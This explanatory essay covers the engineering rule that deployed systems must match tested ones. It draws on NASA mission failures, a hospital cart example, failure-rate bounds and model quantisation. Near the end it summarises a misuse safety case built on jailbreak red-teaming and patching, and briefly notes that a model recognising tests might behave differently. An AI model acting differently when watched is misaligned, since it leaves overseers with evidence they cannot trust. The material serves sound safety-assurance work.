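# Use what you test and test what you use: matching safety evidence to the deployed system

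## What the principle says and where it comes from

"Use what you test and test what you use" is a rule of safety engineering. A test provides evidence about a particular system under particular conditions, so the rule requires the system in service to be the one that was tested, for as long as anyone relies on that evidence. Spaceflight engineers have used versions of the rule for decades, with "fly" in place of "use". It also applies to anything else that people test before relying on it, such as a car's brakes or a language model.

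The rule has two halves, which apply at different times. "Test what you use" governs the choice of what to test. Anyone who tests a stand-in, such as a prototype or last year's version, and treats the result as a verdict on the finished product has broken it. "Use what you test" applies once the tests end. It restricts an organisation to deploying what it has tested. It also restricts later changes, because a software update or a move into rougher surroundings can turn the product into something the tests never covered. A manufacturer that tests the finished product carefully in March and ships an untested update in April has kept the first half of the rule and broken the second.

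### The vocabulary, on one example

A hospital might use a driverless cart to carry linen. The cart's camera sends pictures to a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. The network detects people, and the cart brakes when one is in its way.

The cart's *configuration* is everything that determines how it behaves. This includes the network's weights (the numbers set by training), the code around the network, the precision of the arithmetic, the chip, the camera, the level of confidence at which a guess triggers the brake, and the porter who walks behind with a stop button. Replacing the porter with a supervisor who watches six carts on a screen changes the configuration, even if the cart itself stays the same. The *tested system* is the configuration that went through the trials, and the *deployed system* is the one now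 in use in the corridors. Under the principle, the two should match.

The *operational profile* is the range of situations the cart meets and how often it meets each one. For most of the night it meets empty corridors, at visiting time a crowded lobby, and once in a while a patient lying on the floor. The frequencies matter because they affect how serious a given failure rate is. If the cart fails to detect one in a thousand people lying down, that is a small worry in the laundry basement but a large one in the emergency department, where it meets such people more often.

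A *hazard assessment* lists the ways the cart can cause harm and rates how severe and how likely each harm is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. That probability depends on the configuration and the operational profile. A hazard assessment, like a test, is therefore about a particular system in a particular place, and it goes out of date in the same way.

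All of this feeds into a *safety case*, which the UK's Defence Standard 00-56 describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment" (quoted in Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The *safety evidence* is the test results, analyses and operating records that support the argument. For the cart, the claim might be that it stops in time for people in this hospital, and the evidence might be two thousand trial runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats the argument that connects the evidence to the claim as a separate part of the case, and as the part most likely to go unexamined. This argument has to explain why trials under one set of conditions support a claim about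 the cart in service. One of its premises is that the cart in service is the same as the cart that was tested, and the principle is a way of making that premise true.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after disasters of their own. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases make anything safer, and that a case can become a paperwork exercise. A good safety case also needs more than tests. As Feakins and colleagues put it, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because the test aircraft stayed in the air. They also insist that a safety case should run from the first design work until the system is scrapped, which means checking after each change whether the old evidence still applies.

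### The rule in spaceflight

In March 2000 the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), a panel that had reviewed six of NASA's recent missions to Mars and deep space, reported to the agency's Administrator. It listed "Test-As-You-Fly/Fly-As-You-Test" among the engineering practices that the space programme had proven over the decades.

NASA engineers have since divided the idea differently. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, written for the Artemis programme of crewed flights to the Moon, use "Test Like You Fly" for the whole approach and above all for its conditions: the environment, the sequence of operations, the scenarios a mission will go through. "Test What You Fly" is the part that concerns the article itself, the hardware and software on the test stand and how closely they match what will leave the ground. (Where a ground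 test cannot match flight, engineers record the gap as an exception and assess its risk.)

The hospital cart shows why the distinction is useful. If engineers drive the finished cart around an empty car park, they are testing the system they will use, but under conditions it will not meet. If they instead send a prototype through the lobby at visiting time, the conditions are right, but the prototype has a different chip from the finished cart. In either case, they can truthfully report a long series of realistic tests.

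Like You Fly and What You Fly both describe how to set up a good test, so they don't correspond to the two halves of the rule. "Use what you test" is about what people do after the test, and the Space Shuttle offers examples on both sides.

Before the shuttle's first flight, engineers ran 575 tests on single main engines and only 18 on the Main Propulsion Test Article, a rig with three engines on a flight-weight rear fuselage, fed from a flight-like fuel tank. Those 18 firings exposed at least four significant failures, and engineers redesigned the system to remove several faults that could have destroyed the vehicle. NASA also fired the engines of every newly built orbiter at least once on the ground, for a total of seven firings in thirty years. Gill and colleagues quote a deputy chief engineer as saying that the team learned something new about the vehicle from each one. These tests of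 nearly the whole machine were expensive, and they exposed faults that tests of its parts had missed.

The counter-example is the shuttle flight STS-93 in 1999. Technicians had repaired one of Columbia's engines by jamming pins into two damaged oxygen-injection tubes to plug them. The programme classed this as a standard repair, which did not require a new test firing, so an engine that had been tested extensively before the repair flew without being tested after it. A pin came out in flight and damaged the engine's nozzle. Of the 19 pins that had ever come loose in ground tests, 18 did so in the first firing after the repair, so one firing would very probably have shown whether these two would hold. The team that NASA appointed to investigate told the shuttle programme to adhere to a "fly what you test/test what you fly" methodology. The general rule replaces "fly" with "use".

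### Mars Polar Lander

Later in 1999 NASA lost Mars Polar Lander, and the loss has become a standard lesson in testing. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December, turned to enter the atmosphere and stopped transmitting as planned, but NASA never regained contact. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's centre for deep space missions, managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor.

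Sensors in the landing legs were meant to detect contact with the ground so that the flight computer could shut down the descent engines. The legs unfolded earlier, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the unfolding could make the sensors emit a brief false signal. According to the testimony reproduced in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and false signals of this kind appeared in later tests.

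In the landing sequence that the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team published, the legs unfold 257 seconds after entry, at an altitude of 4.8 kilometres. The computer starts checking for touchdown at about 327 seconds, when the lander is 40 metres up. The false signal would have stayed in memory without effect for about seventy seconds. When the check began, the computer would have found a touchdown already recorded and cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second, or about 80 kilometres an hour, according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers.

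According to the assessment team, the lander's touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during the project's system test, so the test could not show how properly wired sensors behaved. Engineers found and corrected the error but did not repeat the test. The lander therefore went to Mars with wiring that the test had not covered. As with the pins on STS-93, the change was a repair. A repair is a reason to rerun earlier tests, though it can feel like a reason to trust their results more. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) recommends in its entry on the lander that engineers rerun a test after correcting a deficiency in it or revising the hardware or software, unless they have a clear rationale for not doing so.

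A rerun might not have caught the problem. According to the same NASA entry, the false signals were known, but no test plan required anyone to verify that the software was immune to them, so somebody would still have had to notice what the sensors were doing. Two accounts differ slightly on what the programmers were told, but in both, people on the project knew about the signals and the code did not handle them. The assessment team (MPIAT) wrote in its summary that there was no software requirement to clear spurious signals. Dr. Dobb's reported that the software did have to ignore them, but that the written requirement failed to describe them.

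JPL had one more chance to catch the fault after the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost that September. It assembled more than fifty senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. Their fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it, included a premature touchdown signal. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), Lockheed Martin described to the experts how it had designed and tested the software, and the description left them with no concerns. The software did not behave as described, so the experts had assessed the right hazard using an inaccurate description of the software.

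So the project lacked neither data nor analysis. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluation fails when the way people measure does not preserve the assumptions that connect an observation to a claim. Its cases come from automated driving, but the diagnosis fits the lander, where one such assumption was that the wiring in the test was the same as the wiring in flight.

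The industry already counted "test as you fly" among its proven practices, and the assessment team blamed a shortage of money and time more than ignorance for the failure to repeat the test. Cost, schedule, scientific goals and launch vehicle were all fixed, so managers could vary only the risk. The team judged the project underfunded by at least 30 per cent, and schedule pressure led to inadequate analysis and testing.

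The software fault and the failure to repeat the test are established, and the fault very likely destroyed the lander. The lander sent no data during its descent, and the review board called the early engine shutdown the *probable* cause. The board had little doubt, but it could not positively rule out other failures. The lander may have been lost earlier, for instance by losing control on the way down. The assessment team concluded from extensive tests that if the lander did fire its descent engines, the software would almost certainly have destroyed it. Harwood reported for CBS News that one official told reporters, "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us."

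### Deep Space 2

Deep Space 2 was meant to test whether two small probes could survive hitting a planet at high speed. The probes travelled on the same spacecraft and vanished on the same day. Each was to strike the ground at about 200 metres per second inside a shell that would shatter. The probe would then split into two parts joined by a flexible cable, with one staying at the surface and the other driving up to a metre into the soil. The surface part had to withstand a shock of about 60,000 times the Earth's gravity and the buried part about 30,000.

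The original plan included a high-impact test of the whole system. Managers at JPL and NASA cut it because of cost and schedule, and knowingly accepted the risk. The JPL Special Review Board adds, in its chapter on the probes, that nobody ever successfully carried out an impact test of a probe together with its shell. The assessment team called the test programme inadequate and judged the probes not ready for launch.

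The cause of the probes' loss is unknown. The board found four plausible failures but could not call any of them probable, and since both probes struck the same unfamiliar ground, the landing site itself may have been the problem. We therefore can't say that the lack of a full impact test caused the loss. But engineers certainly learned less without it about whether the ten new technologies worked, which was the purpose of the mission. They had only weak evidence from ground tests and, with no signal from Mars, none from flight. A full test beforehand would at least have let them rule out some explanations for the loss.

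### Why learned systems strain the rule

Mars Polar Lander ran on conventional software, so its fault was easy to state once investigators knew where to look. The missing requirement was to discard any touchdown signal that arrived before the check began. An engineer can read the code to see whether it meets that requirement, test it, and repeat the test after every later change, a practice called regression testing.

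Whether existing guidance on testing is enough depends on the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compares two hypothetical American defence programmes. The first is a flight-planning tool with known logic that always gives the same output for the same input. The existing guidance, which includes regression tests, is generally sufficient for it. The second is an AI-based targeting system. That programme also has to define acceptable performance when outputs vary by chance and operating conditions shift, so the existing guidance needs a supplement.

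Nobody can write a definition of a person for the hospital cart's network, so the engineers trained it on pictures with the people marked. Suppose the supplier retrains the network to recognise people in wheelchairs sooner. Repeating the old trials would show the engineers only whether the cart still passes those trials. They would need more trials to check anything else, because no document states what the network was supposed to do.

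Learned systems also weaken the part of a safety case that rests on design. An aircraft maker can argue from the design as well as from tests. Developers of the most capable AI models cannot interpret their models' inner workings, as Richard and colleagues point out, so they rely mainly on observing how a model responds to selected inputs. When the design provides less evidence, the safety case depends more on the tests, and a mismatch between the tested and deployed systems undermines it more.

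Safety standards allow engineers to accept a component as "proven in use" after a long record of safe service, but only under strict conditions. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) cites two such standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, which set criteria such as the period of use, the number of operations and the failure rate. It warns that these conditions can keep developers from rapidly improving a learned component by retraining it or moving it to a new chip. The second half of the rule, "test what you use", limits developers in the same way, because a year of safe running in the hospital is evidence only for the network that ran there. An improved network has no record of its own, and its supplier has a strong incentive to treat the old record as if it still counted.

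Declining updates is not enough for some systems. Richard and colleagues write about AI agents in military command, which are models equipped with tools, a memory and a loop that lets them act over many steps. They observe that established test methods do not need a list of every possible behaviour, but do need the range of behaviour to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. That range is hard to bound when an agent chooses its own sources and tools as it goes. An agent that retains what it has seen is also not the same system from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change, so its owners can decline every update for a month and still end up using something they did not test. The cart's network keeps no memory between one corridor and the next, so its owners can keep it unchanged by declining updates.

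## What a test result proves about the system in use

Suppose the hospital accepts an update to its linen cart after all. The engineers want to know how much they can infer from the old trials about the cart with the new network. They can work this out with elementary probability, provided they separate possible changes in the cart from possible changes in its working conditions.

### A ceiling on the failure rate

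A *demand* is an occasion on which a system has to respond correctly. For the cart, each decision whether to brake is a demand. Engineers can state reliability as the probability of failure per demand. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this measure for neural networks that sort inputs into classes. It is called the probability of misclassification per random input, where "random" means drawn from the operational profile.

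The old trials used the old network under trial conditions, so they do not measure that probability directly. To get from one to the other, the engineers need three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the tested cart fails on a demand drawn at random from the trial conditions.
- *d* is the probability that, on a demand of that same kind, the deployed cart fails where the tested cart would not.
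- *v* is the *total variation distance* between the test profile and the operational profile. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two profiles give to any one set of situations.

Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of demands in the trials came from empty corridors, 39 per cent from people walking and 1 per cent from someone lying on the floor. In service the figures are 50, 45 and 5. The probability that somebody is there, walking or lying, was 40 per cent in the trials and is 50 per cent in service. No other grouping gives a wider gap, so *v* is 0.10.

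The deployed cart's probability of failure per demand is then at most *p* + *d* + *v*. The proof takes two steps.

The first step replaces the tested cart with the deployed one under the same trial conditions. Whenever the deployed cart fails on a test-like demand, the tested cart would either have failed on it too or handled it. The probability that both fail is at most *p*, and the probability that only the deployed cart fails is *d*. The deployed cart therefore fails under trial conditions with probability at most *p* + *d*.

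The second step changes the conditions and leaves the cart alone. Take the set of all situations in which the deployed cart fails. Under the test profile this set has a probability of at most *p* + *d*, and by the definition of *v* no set of situations can be more than *v* likelier in service than it was in the trials. Adding *v* gives the ceiling. (If the cart's response to a situation varies by chance, the argument still works, with each situation weighted by the probability that the cart fails in it.)

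The sum is only an upper limit on how bad the updated cart could be, given the engineers' evidence. It is not an estimate, and the updated cart may well be safer than the old one.

### A worked example

If the old cart's probability of failing on each demand is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers can rule out any *p* that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. Setting the chance to exactly 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the cart went through 30,000 demands without a failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below about 1 in 10,000.

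After the update, the engineers run both networks on 3,000 demands and find no difference. The same rule puts *d* below 1 in 1,000. If the conditions match perfectly, so that *v* is zero, the ceiling for the updated cart is 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in 1,000, or 11 in 10,000. That is eleven times the ceiling for the cart they tested. The confidence also drops, to at least 90 per cent, because the method behind each limit goes wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one limit is wrong may reach 10 per cent.

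Nearly all of that loss comes from the short comparison. Ten times as many clean trials of the old cart would have lowered the ceiling for the new one only from 11 in 10,000 to 10.1 in 10,000. Extending the comparison to 30,000 demands instead would lower it to 2 in 10,000.

If the engineers had ignored the old evidence and tested the new network on those 3,000 demands, knowing the right answer to each, a run with no failures would have put its failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. That is slightly better than the result they got by inheriting the old evidence. A comparison is therefore worth making only if it takes less effort per demand than a fresh test, so that they can run many more demands.

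A *paired test*, which runs two configurations on the same inputs and counts where they differ, usually takes less work than counting failures because it needs no correct answers. To count failures, someone has to mark which pictures show a person. Where both networks give the same output, the new one cannot have failed where the old one succeeded. Where they disagree, a person can check those few pictures and discard the ones the new network got right. The comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both networks share, but *p* already covers them.

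Paired tests have their own difficulties. Thirty thousand pictures from one afternoon are mostly near-copies, so they count for far fewer than 30,000 independent demands. A language model that chooses its words partly by chance will produce different text on two runs, so its testers have to compare something coarser than wording, such as whether it refused, and run the old version against itself to see how much variation is normal. If one version brakes a cart half a second later than the other, its camera takes different pictures from then on. Recorded inputs can show where the two versions first differ, but engineers need live trials to find out what happens next.

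### When the conditions differ

The worked example set *v* to zero. With the corridor figures above, *v* is 0.10 and the ceiling rises above 1 in 10, which is too high to be useful. The ceiling is so high because it allows for the worst case, in which the cart fails on every extra demand.

Engineers who know the failure rate in each kind of situation can do better by weighting each rate by how often the situation occurs in service. If the cart misses 1 in 1,000 people lying down, and their share of demands rises from 1 to 5 per cent, this adds only 4 failures per 100,000 demands. But the method works only for situations on the engineers' list, and only if the trials within each heading resemble service. If everybody who lay down in the trials wore dark overalls, the rate for patients in white gowns is unknown. Three broad headings also group together situations that differ in this way, so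 a *v* calculated from them is too low.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, address part of the problem by setting a boundary around the intended use and assuming the worst outside it. In their example, a network that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany may miss no more than 2 in 1,000 without giving a warning. To show this with 99.99 per cent confidence using 100,000 test pictures of stop signs, the network must miss fewer than 149.

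However, a car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign the sign. Kläs and colleagues suppose that this puts 5 in 10,000 uses outside the boundary, and they count every one as a failure because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it. The test then has to show a miss rate of no more than about 1.5 in 1,000. If the people who labelled the test pictures also got 1 in 1,000 wrong, the permitted rate drops to 0.5 in 1,000. Together, these two deductions use up three-quarters of the original allowance, leaving a quarter for the network's own misses. The developer can recover some of the allowance with monitors that catch failures as they happen, or with a position check that detects when the car has left Germany.

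The share of use outside the boundary corresponds to *v* here, assuming the test pictures are representative of everything inside. Kläs and colleagues include no term for a change to the network itself. Such a term would enter the sum in the same way as the labelling errors, and at the sizes in the hospital example it would weaken the result to a similar degree. The share outside the boundary is also the least certain number in their calculation. They say that statistics alone usually can't provide it, so developers have to rely on expert estimates.

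Many tests are not designed to produce a failure rate. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing that assesses reliability from testing that tries to find as many faults as possible. They knew of only two recent studies of learned components that explicitly used the operational profile in testing. A team that finds forty inputs that make a network fail has given its developers forty things to fix, but no estimate of how often the network will fail in service.

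A large number of trials also cannot make up for a condition that never occurs in them. *Test Like You Fly* (White, 2010), an Aerospace Corporation guide for the US Air Force, describes a small satellite called STEP Mission 1, which was to circle the Earth about every 100 minutes. Its contractor rehearsed a single orbit at different temperatures, setting the clock back to zero each time. A later test let the clock run for twelve hours. About fifteen minutes into the second orbit, data from the secondary instruments overwrote data from the main one, a fault that nobody could have corrected in space. Thousands more rehearsals would not have revealed it, because each covered only a first orbit. Nearly every orbit in service would be a later one, so *v* was close to 1.

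### Grounds for carrying evidence over

To apply old evidence to a new configuration, engineers can argue that the new system is identical to the tested one, that they have shown the two to be equivalent, or that the tested system was worse in every respect that matters.

If the systems are identical, *d* is zero and the old evidence carries over in full, as long as the conditions match. With hardware, a repair is enough to make the systems no longer identical. White cites studies at the Aerospace Corporation in which units that had been substantially reworked and replaced late in testing had three times the usual risk of a fault in flight. Software is easier to copy exactly, and anyone can check that two files of weights match bit for bit. But the weights are only part of the configuration, and the same file can run with different arithmetic or behind different filters.

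To show that two systems are equivalent, engineers need a comparison that could have revealed a difference. In March 1990 a commercial Titan rocket failed to release its satellite, Intelsat 603. The previous Titan had carried two satellites, but this one carried only one, so the release command had to go to the correct one of two positions. The rocket was wired for one position, and the software sent the command to the other. Before launch, the engineers ran a general-purpose test that sent the command to both positions, so a rocket wired either way would have passed.

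Matching scores are weak evidence that an old network's test results apply to its replacement. If both networks get 99 per cent on a set of daytime pictures, the engineers still don't know whether the night trials, which they did not repeat, would come out as before. A model stored with fewer bits can also keep its average score while some of its individual answers change.

The remaining argument uses a stand-in that is deliberately worse than the system in use. If a cart with worn brakes and a double load stops in time, a cart with good brakes and a normal load should stop sooner. Engineers like this argument because they only need to know which system is worse, not by how much. But a stand-in is worse only with respect to a particular claim, in this case that the cart stops in time. The cart with good brakes stops more sharply, so it is more likely to throw its load forward onto someone's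 feet, and a test with worn brakes would underestimate that risk.

A stand-in can also be unintentionally easier on a system than the real thing. Gill and colleagues describe a ground test of the US laboratory module for the International Space Station in which the main flight computers crashed. The software laboratory had simulated the data traffic inaccurately, and engineers found the problem only when they ran the whole module with its equipment working at once. They reworked the software before launch.

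Developers of language models often test a model without its filters as a stand-in for the deployed system. If the bare model cannot help a novice build a weapon, adding filters will not give it that ability. The test can therefore set an upper limit on what the deployed system can do, provided that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability and that the deployed version has no extra help, such as a search tool, that the bare model lacked. The test does not show whether the filters work, so if the bare model turns out to be dangerous, the developer still needs evidence that the filters make it safe. Filters can also cause harm, for instance by blocking an urgent medical question, and a test without them cannot detect that.

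### A safety case that relies on safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety argument a hypothetical developer could make for an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and retrains its models every day against newly found *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round safeguards.

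The argument uses tests of the assistant both with and without safeguards. The developer uses the tests without safeguards to estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow over time with the assistant's full help. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then measures how long it takes to extract answers to harmful requests from the guarded version. The developer adds that time to the novice's schedule. Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and would ask for three a day. Without safeguards, he has them after 30 days. If getting 90 answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days of work, he has them after 90 days. Fewer people would persist for that long, so the expected harm falls. The developer calculates the risk by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the average chance of success and the damage done by a success, then compares it with the risk if it had released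 no assistant.

The assistant without safeguards also serves as a worst case, because a jailbreak that worked on every request would make the safeguarded assistant behave like it. Clymer and colleagues simulate someone publishing such a jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level, longer than the one month the developer allows itself to respond. They call the model behind these figures a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so the structure of the argument is more useful than the three-month figure.

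One claim in the case is that the safeguards in the test are a "conservative proxy" for the safeguards in deployment. Apart from account bans, the two differ only in how often the developer patches jailbreaks. It does so every 24 hours in deployment, but in the test it does so every 24 hours or after every three answers that a red-teamer extracts, whichever comes sooner. The tested safeguards therefore appear stronger than the deployed ones, whereas a conservative proxy would be weaker.

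Clymer and colleagues argue that a real novice could use only a few answers a day before turning to the rest of his work, and that the developer would have patched the jailbreak by the next day. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak, however, could run all the test requests through it in an afternoon, so in the test the developer patches it after three answers to reproduce the novice's limit.

The claim depends on the judgement that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If a novice could use ten, he would get ten in deployment before the daily patch, while the red-teamer got three, and the test would overstate the protection. A novice could also store answers, so if he knows on Monday what he will need all month, he has good reason to ask for all of it that day. Clymer and colleagues rightly say that the number should be an upper limit for the whole course of an attempt,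 but the only support their example gives for the figure of three is expert opinion.

Other differences between test and deployment tend to make the test overstate the risk. The red-teamers are more skilled than novices, can attempt the easiest requests first, and learn how good each extracted answer is. These advantages might outweigh the faster patching in the test. But the faster patching makes the test understate the risk, so the developer can't say that the stand-in is worse in every respect and has to measure the differences and weigh them against each other.

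The developer tests account bans separately. Red-teamers in the main test keep their accounts, but they are told when they would have lost one, and the developer adds a time penalty. It bases the penalty on another exercise, in which a second team tries to get round the identity checks. This keeps the main test practical, but the result then depends on the assumption that the two delays simply add up. The case also depends on the model behaving in the test as it does in deployment, which a model that recognises tests might not do. Finally, the case applies "use what you test" as a separate claim that the developer will keep the safeguards in place or improve them, and continue testing them, for as long as the assistant is available.

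### When an exact match is impossible

A sceptic could say that this standard is impossible to meet. Nobody tests exactly what they use under exactly the conditions of use, and sometimes it would be reckless to try. The hospital, for example, should not test the cart by laying real patients in front of it.

Spaceflight engineers have faced this objection from the start, because they cannot test a spacecraft in orbit before launching it. White's guide allows for this. One of its basic rules is to do only sensible things with the flight hardware, which excludes tests known to damage it. Another is "When you can't test like you fly - worry (or do risk management)".

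The engineers start with a description of the mission and list the tests that would reproduce it. They then ask whether each test is physically possible, practical, able to reveal the kind of flaw they fear, and worth the money. For example, large solar panels often cannot unfold inside a vacuum chamber, so the engineers may run the spacecraft's automatic start-up sequence there with the panels folded, and test the unfolding somewhere else.

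The engineers record each such departure as an exception, as NASA's do, and ask whether it could hide a flaw that would end the mission. A single activity may involve hundreds of characteristics, so they also work backwards from the ways the mission could fail and concentrate on the exceptions relevant to those failures. For each potentially fatal flaw, they use another test or analysis to look for evidence that it is absent, and if they find the flaw, they fix it. If they can neither find that evidence nor fix the flaw with the resources they have, they pass the problem up to the programme's managers, who must find more resources or accept the risk "KNOWINGLY" (White's capitals).

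Testing the system you use is meant to prevent failures like the Hubble Space Telescope's. The telescope's main mirror was slightly too flat, and the project checked it with the same equipment that had caused the error. A test of the assembled telescope would have exposed the fault almost at once, but the project skipped it because of the cost. The test would have cost far less than the shuttle flight that later went up to correct the fault.

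White rates exceptions by their consequences and leaves probability out. She argues that a flaw is either there or it isn't, and that engineers would have rated virtually all the flaws that ended missions as unlikely before launch. The second point is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers tend to fix the flaws they think likely. Those that survive to cause a failure will mostly be ones they thought unlikely, and nobody counts the many unlikely flaws that turned out not to exist. Still, the policy makes sense for a single spacecraft on a single mission, where nobody can run 30,000 trials and a low probability is often just an opinion. The hospital's engineers can run that many, so they can estimate probabilities for some departures, such as a new network or a different mix of corridors, and rate the rest by consequences.

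Some evidence suggests the departures are worth the effort. White reports on 50 rehearsals of whole missions, with 23 spacecraft linked to their ground systems. Engineers had already checked these spacecraft against their requirements, yet the average rehearsal exposed 3.6 faults serious enough to degrade the mission.

The process can also become mere paperwork. Gill and colleagues observe that NASA's programmes often record and accept their gaps at the end, when little time or money remains to address them. They propose that engineers assess each gap while planning the test, score how closely the test set-up matches flight, and keep all exceptions in one database that managers review before launch. They also want an independent assessment of every software change made after the last round of joint testing, with repeat tests if the risk is too high.

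An exception is a known difference, so the process cannot account for differences that nobody has noticed. If the cart's supplier changes the network without telling the hospital, the engineers will not know to list the change.

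## Converting a trained model for the hardware it runs on

A network can change without anybody retraining it. Suppose the cart's supplier trains and tests the network on a rack of powerful processors, then prepares it for the small chip inside the cart. The supplier first *exports* the network by writing its weights and sequence of operations to a file that other software can read. It then *quantises* the weights, storing each one with fewer bits so that the network needs less memory. Finally, a *compiler* turns the operations into instructions that the chip executes. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a compiler first rearranges the operations, for instance by fusing several into one, then adapts them to the hardware and produces machine code.

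Any of these steps can alter the network's answers. The precision, the code and the chip are all part of the configuration, so changing any of them changes the configuration, although the supplier may well think of the result as the same network because it was not retrained. The old evidence applies to the converted network only if somebody can put a limit on *d*, the probability that the converted network fails where the tested one would not.

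Suppliers have good reasons to convert. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Before You Deploy*, ran the model that controls a robot arm with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Its median response time fell from 2,030 to 1,485 milliseconds and its peak memory from 5.19 to 2.93 gigabytes. (Fewer bits don't always mean more speed. A 3-bit version used less memory still but took 2,404 milliseconds.)

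### From a rounding error to a different decision

Four of the weights in the cart's network are 0.84, −0.31, 0.13 and 0.05. In a simple form of quantisation, the software stores each weight as a whole number, called its code, and keeps one *scale* for all four. Multiplying a code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. With four bits, the codes can run from −7 to 7, so the software sets the scale to 0.84 ÷ 7 = 0.12 to give the largest weight the code 7. With eight bits, the codes run from −127 to 127 and the scale is about 0.0066.

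| Original weight | 4-bit code | Value after 4-bit rounding | 8-bit code | Value after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7 | 0.84 | 127 | 0.840 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.36 | −47 | −0.311 |
| 0.13 | 1 | 0.12 | 20 | 0.132 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.00 | 8 | 0.053 |

Suppose the network's last step multiplies these weights by four inputs, adds up the results and brakes the cart if the total exceeds 0.25. For the inputs 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, the original and 8-bit weights both give 0.29, so the cart brakes, but the 4-bit weights give 0.18 and it doesn't. If the first input is 1 instead of 0.5, the original weights give 0.71 and the 4-bit weights give 0.60, so the cart brakes either way.

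Rounding changes a decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. If conversion never shifts a score by more than some amount *e*, then *d* is at most the share of demands whose original scores lie within *e* of the threshold. In an empty corridor that share may be tiny. A person half hidden behind a trolley is more likely to produce a borderline score, so the decisions that change tend to be on demands that were already difficult. A language model makes a similar choice at every word. When two candidate words are nearly tied, a small error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

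The size of the error depends on which weights share a scale, as well as on the number of bits. If a weight of 4.2 shared the scale with the four above, the 4-bit scale would grow to 0.6. The first two weights would become 0.6 and −0.6, and the other two would become zero. Many formats therefore give each small block of weights its own scale. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of one robot model that used the same rounding method and could both be described as "3-bit". The version with a separate scale for every 128 weights succeeded in 97.40 per cent of simulated tasks, and the version with one scale for each channel of weights succeeded in 20.05 per cent.

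A compiler can change a model's results without changing its weights, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so 2,049 can't be represented. If the chip adds 1 to 2,048, the result rounds back to 2,048, and the same happens if it adds another 1. If it adds the two 1s first and then adds 2,048, it gets 2,050. A compiler that regroups additions for speed can therefore change the total. One such difference rarely matters, but a network performs millions or billions of additions, and some of its scores will be close to a threshold, where a small difference can change the decision.

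### Models that kept their scores and stopped refusing

Developers often check a quantised language model's quality scores first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether a good quality score justifies skipping the safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six openly available models from four families, with up to about seven billion weights each.

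Most of the formats belong to GGUF, the file type used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Their names, such as Q8_0 or Q4_K_M, include the approximate number of bits per weight. The other two, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample data to decide how to round the weights, here to four bits.

Each combination answered up to 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The quality scores included BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer. The safety prompts tested whether the model refused harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks, answered truthfully and avoided social bias. Kadadekar labelled a version a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while its quality fell by no more than 2, or rose.

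Nine versions met that definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it with a quality drop of 2.12 points. The nine included seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions. The worst was the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. The refusal rate fell by 62 points in the AWQ version of the same model and by 55 in the GPTQ version of Microsoft's Phi-2, and both had higher BERTScores than before. For the larger Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, the refusal rates of the AWQ and GPTQ versions fell by 12 to 23 points. A developer who looked only at quality would plausibly have approved all of these versions.

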